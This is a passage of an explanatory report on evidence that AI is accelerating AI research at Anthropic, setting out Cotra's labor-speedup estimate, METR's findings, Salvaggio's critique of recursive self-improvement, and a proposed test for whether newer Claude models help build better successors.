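If AI has doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, it must have made the researchers much more than twice as fast. Cotra derives the size of the researchers' speedup in three steps.

The first separates software from hardware. Models improve because algorithms get better and companies use more computing power to train them. If both contributed equally to the old pace, each supplied one unit out of two. To double the pace to four units without faster growth in compute, software's contribution must rise from one unit to three. If software had contributed twice as much as compute, software progress would have to become 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times, since some of the acceleration may have other causes.

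The second step accounts for the chips that experiments need. Cotra assumes that labor and compute matter equally and can partly replace each other, so that

pace of software progress ∝ √(labor × compute)

With the same compute, software progress that is two to three times as fast then needs four to nine times as much labor.

The last step allows for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, so the contribution from AI must keep growing to hold the new pace. Cotra estimates, with wide uncertainty, that after several months this requires about ten times the labor. She notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about 12.

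The result is most sensitive to the second step. If compute has a weight of two-thirds, as in Ho and Whitfill's calculation, the acceleration must be cubed rather than squared, so the same acceleration needs eight to 27 times as much labor. Either the researchers have sped up enormously, or AI contributed less to the doubling than METR thinks. Staff reports of 12 times as much output fit the first explanation, but they have the same weakness as the earlier polls.

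A pace 1.9 times the old one also doesn't prove compounding, since a one-off speed-up could produce the same figure. METR's main estimate compares the slope of benchmark scores before October 2025 with the slope afterward, and a year of noisy scores is too short to show reliably whether the slope is still increasing. Cotra's argument suggests that AI's contribution has been growing even while the slope held steady, but that conclusion depends on her model because the benchmark scores can't show it.

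METR also looked for reasons the acceleration might stop. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. The material Anthropic removed includes the analysis behind that finding.

### What critics and experts dispute

Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, argues that these measurements provide little evidence about a system's ability to improve itself. Benchmarks can include only problems that fit on a test, usually those whose answers a computer can check. Developers train their models on these same kinds of problems, so scores rise fastest where the training signal is best. Code is one of these areas, and progress there does not show that a model can decide what is worth trying.

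Salvaggio also questions what the "self" in self-improvement is. Many copies of one model tend to choose similar tasks and approaches. He compares the result, when there is no new input, to a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker. SILVR and R-Zero give this concern some support, since both lost variety as they trained on their own attempts. But the comparison fits a closed loop better than a company, where people, users and new experiments keep supplying outside information.

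Salvaggio's best evidence is a study from the summer of 2026, in which AI agents worked on the research questions of unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did not see the papers, and the researchers who wrote them graded the results. The agents could build the software for an experiment, but they did badly at choosing hypotheses, deciding what evidence would settle a question, and starting over when an approach failed.

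Anthropic accepts that Claude is much weaker at choosing goals than at pursuing them, but argues that this may not slow progress much. Breakthroughs such as the transformer come years apart, and most of the work in between is scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it. If people do only the small share of the work that sets the direction, each of them can steer far more research than before. Anthropic also suggests that judgment may be a skill that models lack at first and later acquire, like explaining jokes.

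Amdahl's law gives a way to check the first part of this answer. If choosing a direction took 10% of researchers' time and AI cannot speed it up, their output can rise at most tenfold, even if everything else becomes instant. For a twelvefold gain, that share must be about 8% or less. Anthropic describes the share as a single-digit percentage, which is only just consistent with its staff's reports. People's judgment may also get worse when they have to make ten times as many decisions a day. Code review could become another limit, as Anthropic expects if people can't read code as fast as Claude writes it.

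Specialists outside the companies also disagree about how far AI will automate AI research. *When AI Builds AI* reports on a July 2025 workshop held by CSET, a research center at Georgetown. Some experts expect AI to fully automate the research, while others see its use there as an ordinary extension of existing software tools. The participants agreed that increasing automation could bring a major strategic surprise. Some forecasters have since changed their forecasts because of the METR assessment. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

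### Where experiments and records agree and clash

In both the experiments and the company records, AI is very good at improving something a computer can measure, such as the speed of a program or the score of a small trained model. It is much less reliable at choosing which question to work on. METR's interviews at Anthropic similarly indicate that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers saw early signs that it might soon.

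SiGPlan, SILVR and R-Zero made most of their progress in the first few rounds, while METR found no sign at Anthropic that progress was about to slow. Both findings can be true. The first three systems kept the same kind of task, method and model size, so they could use up what there was to learn. Anthropic changes the task, method and model size whenever progress slows, and its people decide how. Its record is therefore evidence about a company that uses AI rather than a loop that runs by itself.

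The sources conflict more sharply over recursion. No experiment has yet met both of Luo and colleagues' conditions, whereas METR attributes most of a doubling in the pace of progress to AI. METR's claim is weaker than a claim of recursion, because AI, like a faster chip, can speed up research without its improvements helping to produce the next ones. To test whether they do help, Anthropic could give two teams the same starting model, chips and number of weeks, with one team using the latest Claude and the other a version from 2025. If the first team built a better successor, the newer Claude would have been more useful for improving the model. Repeating the test with each team using its own successor would show whether the lead grows.
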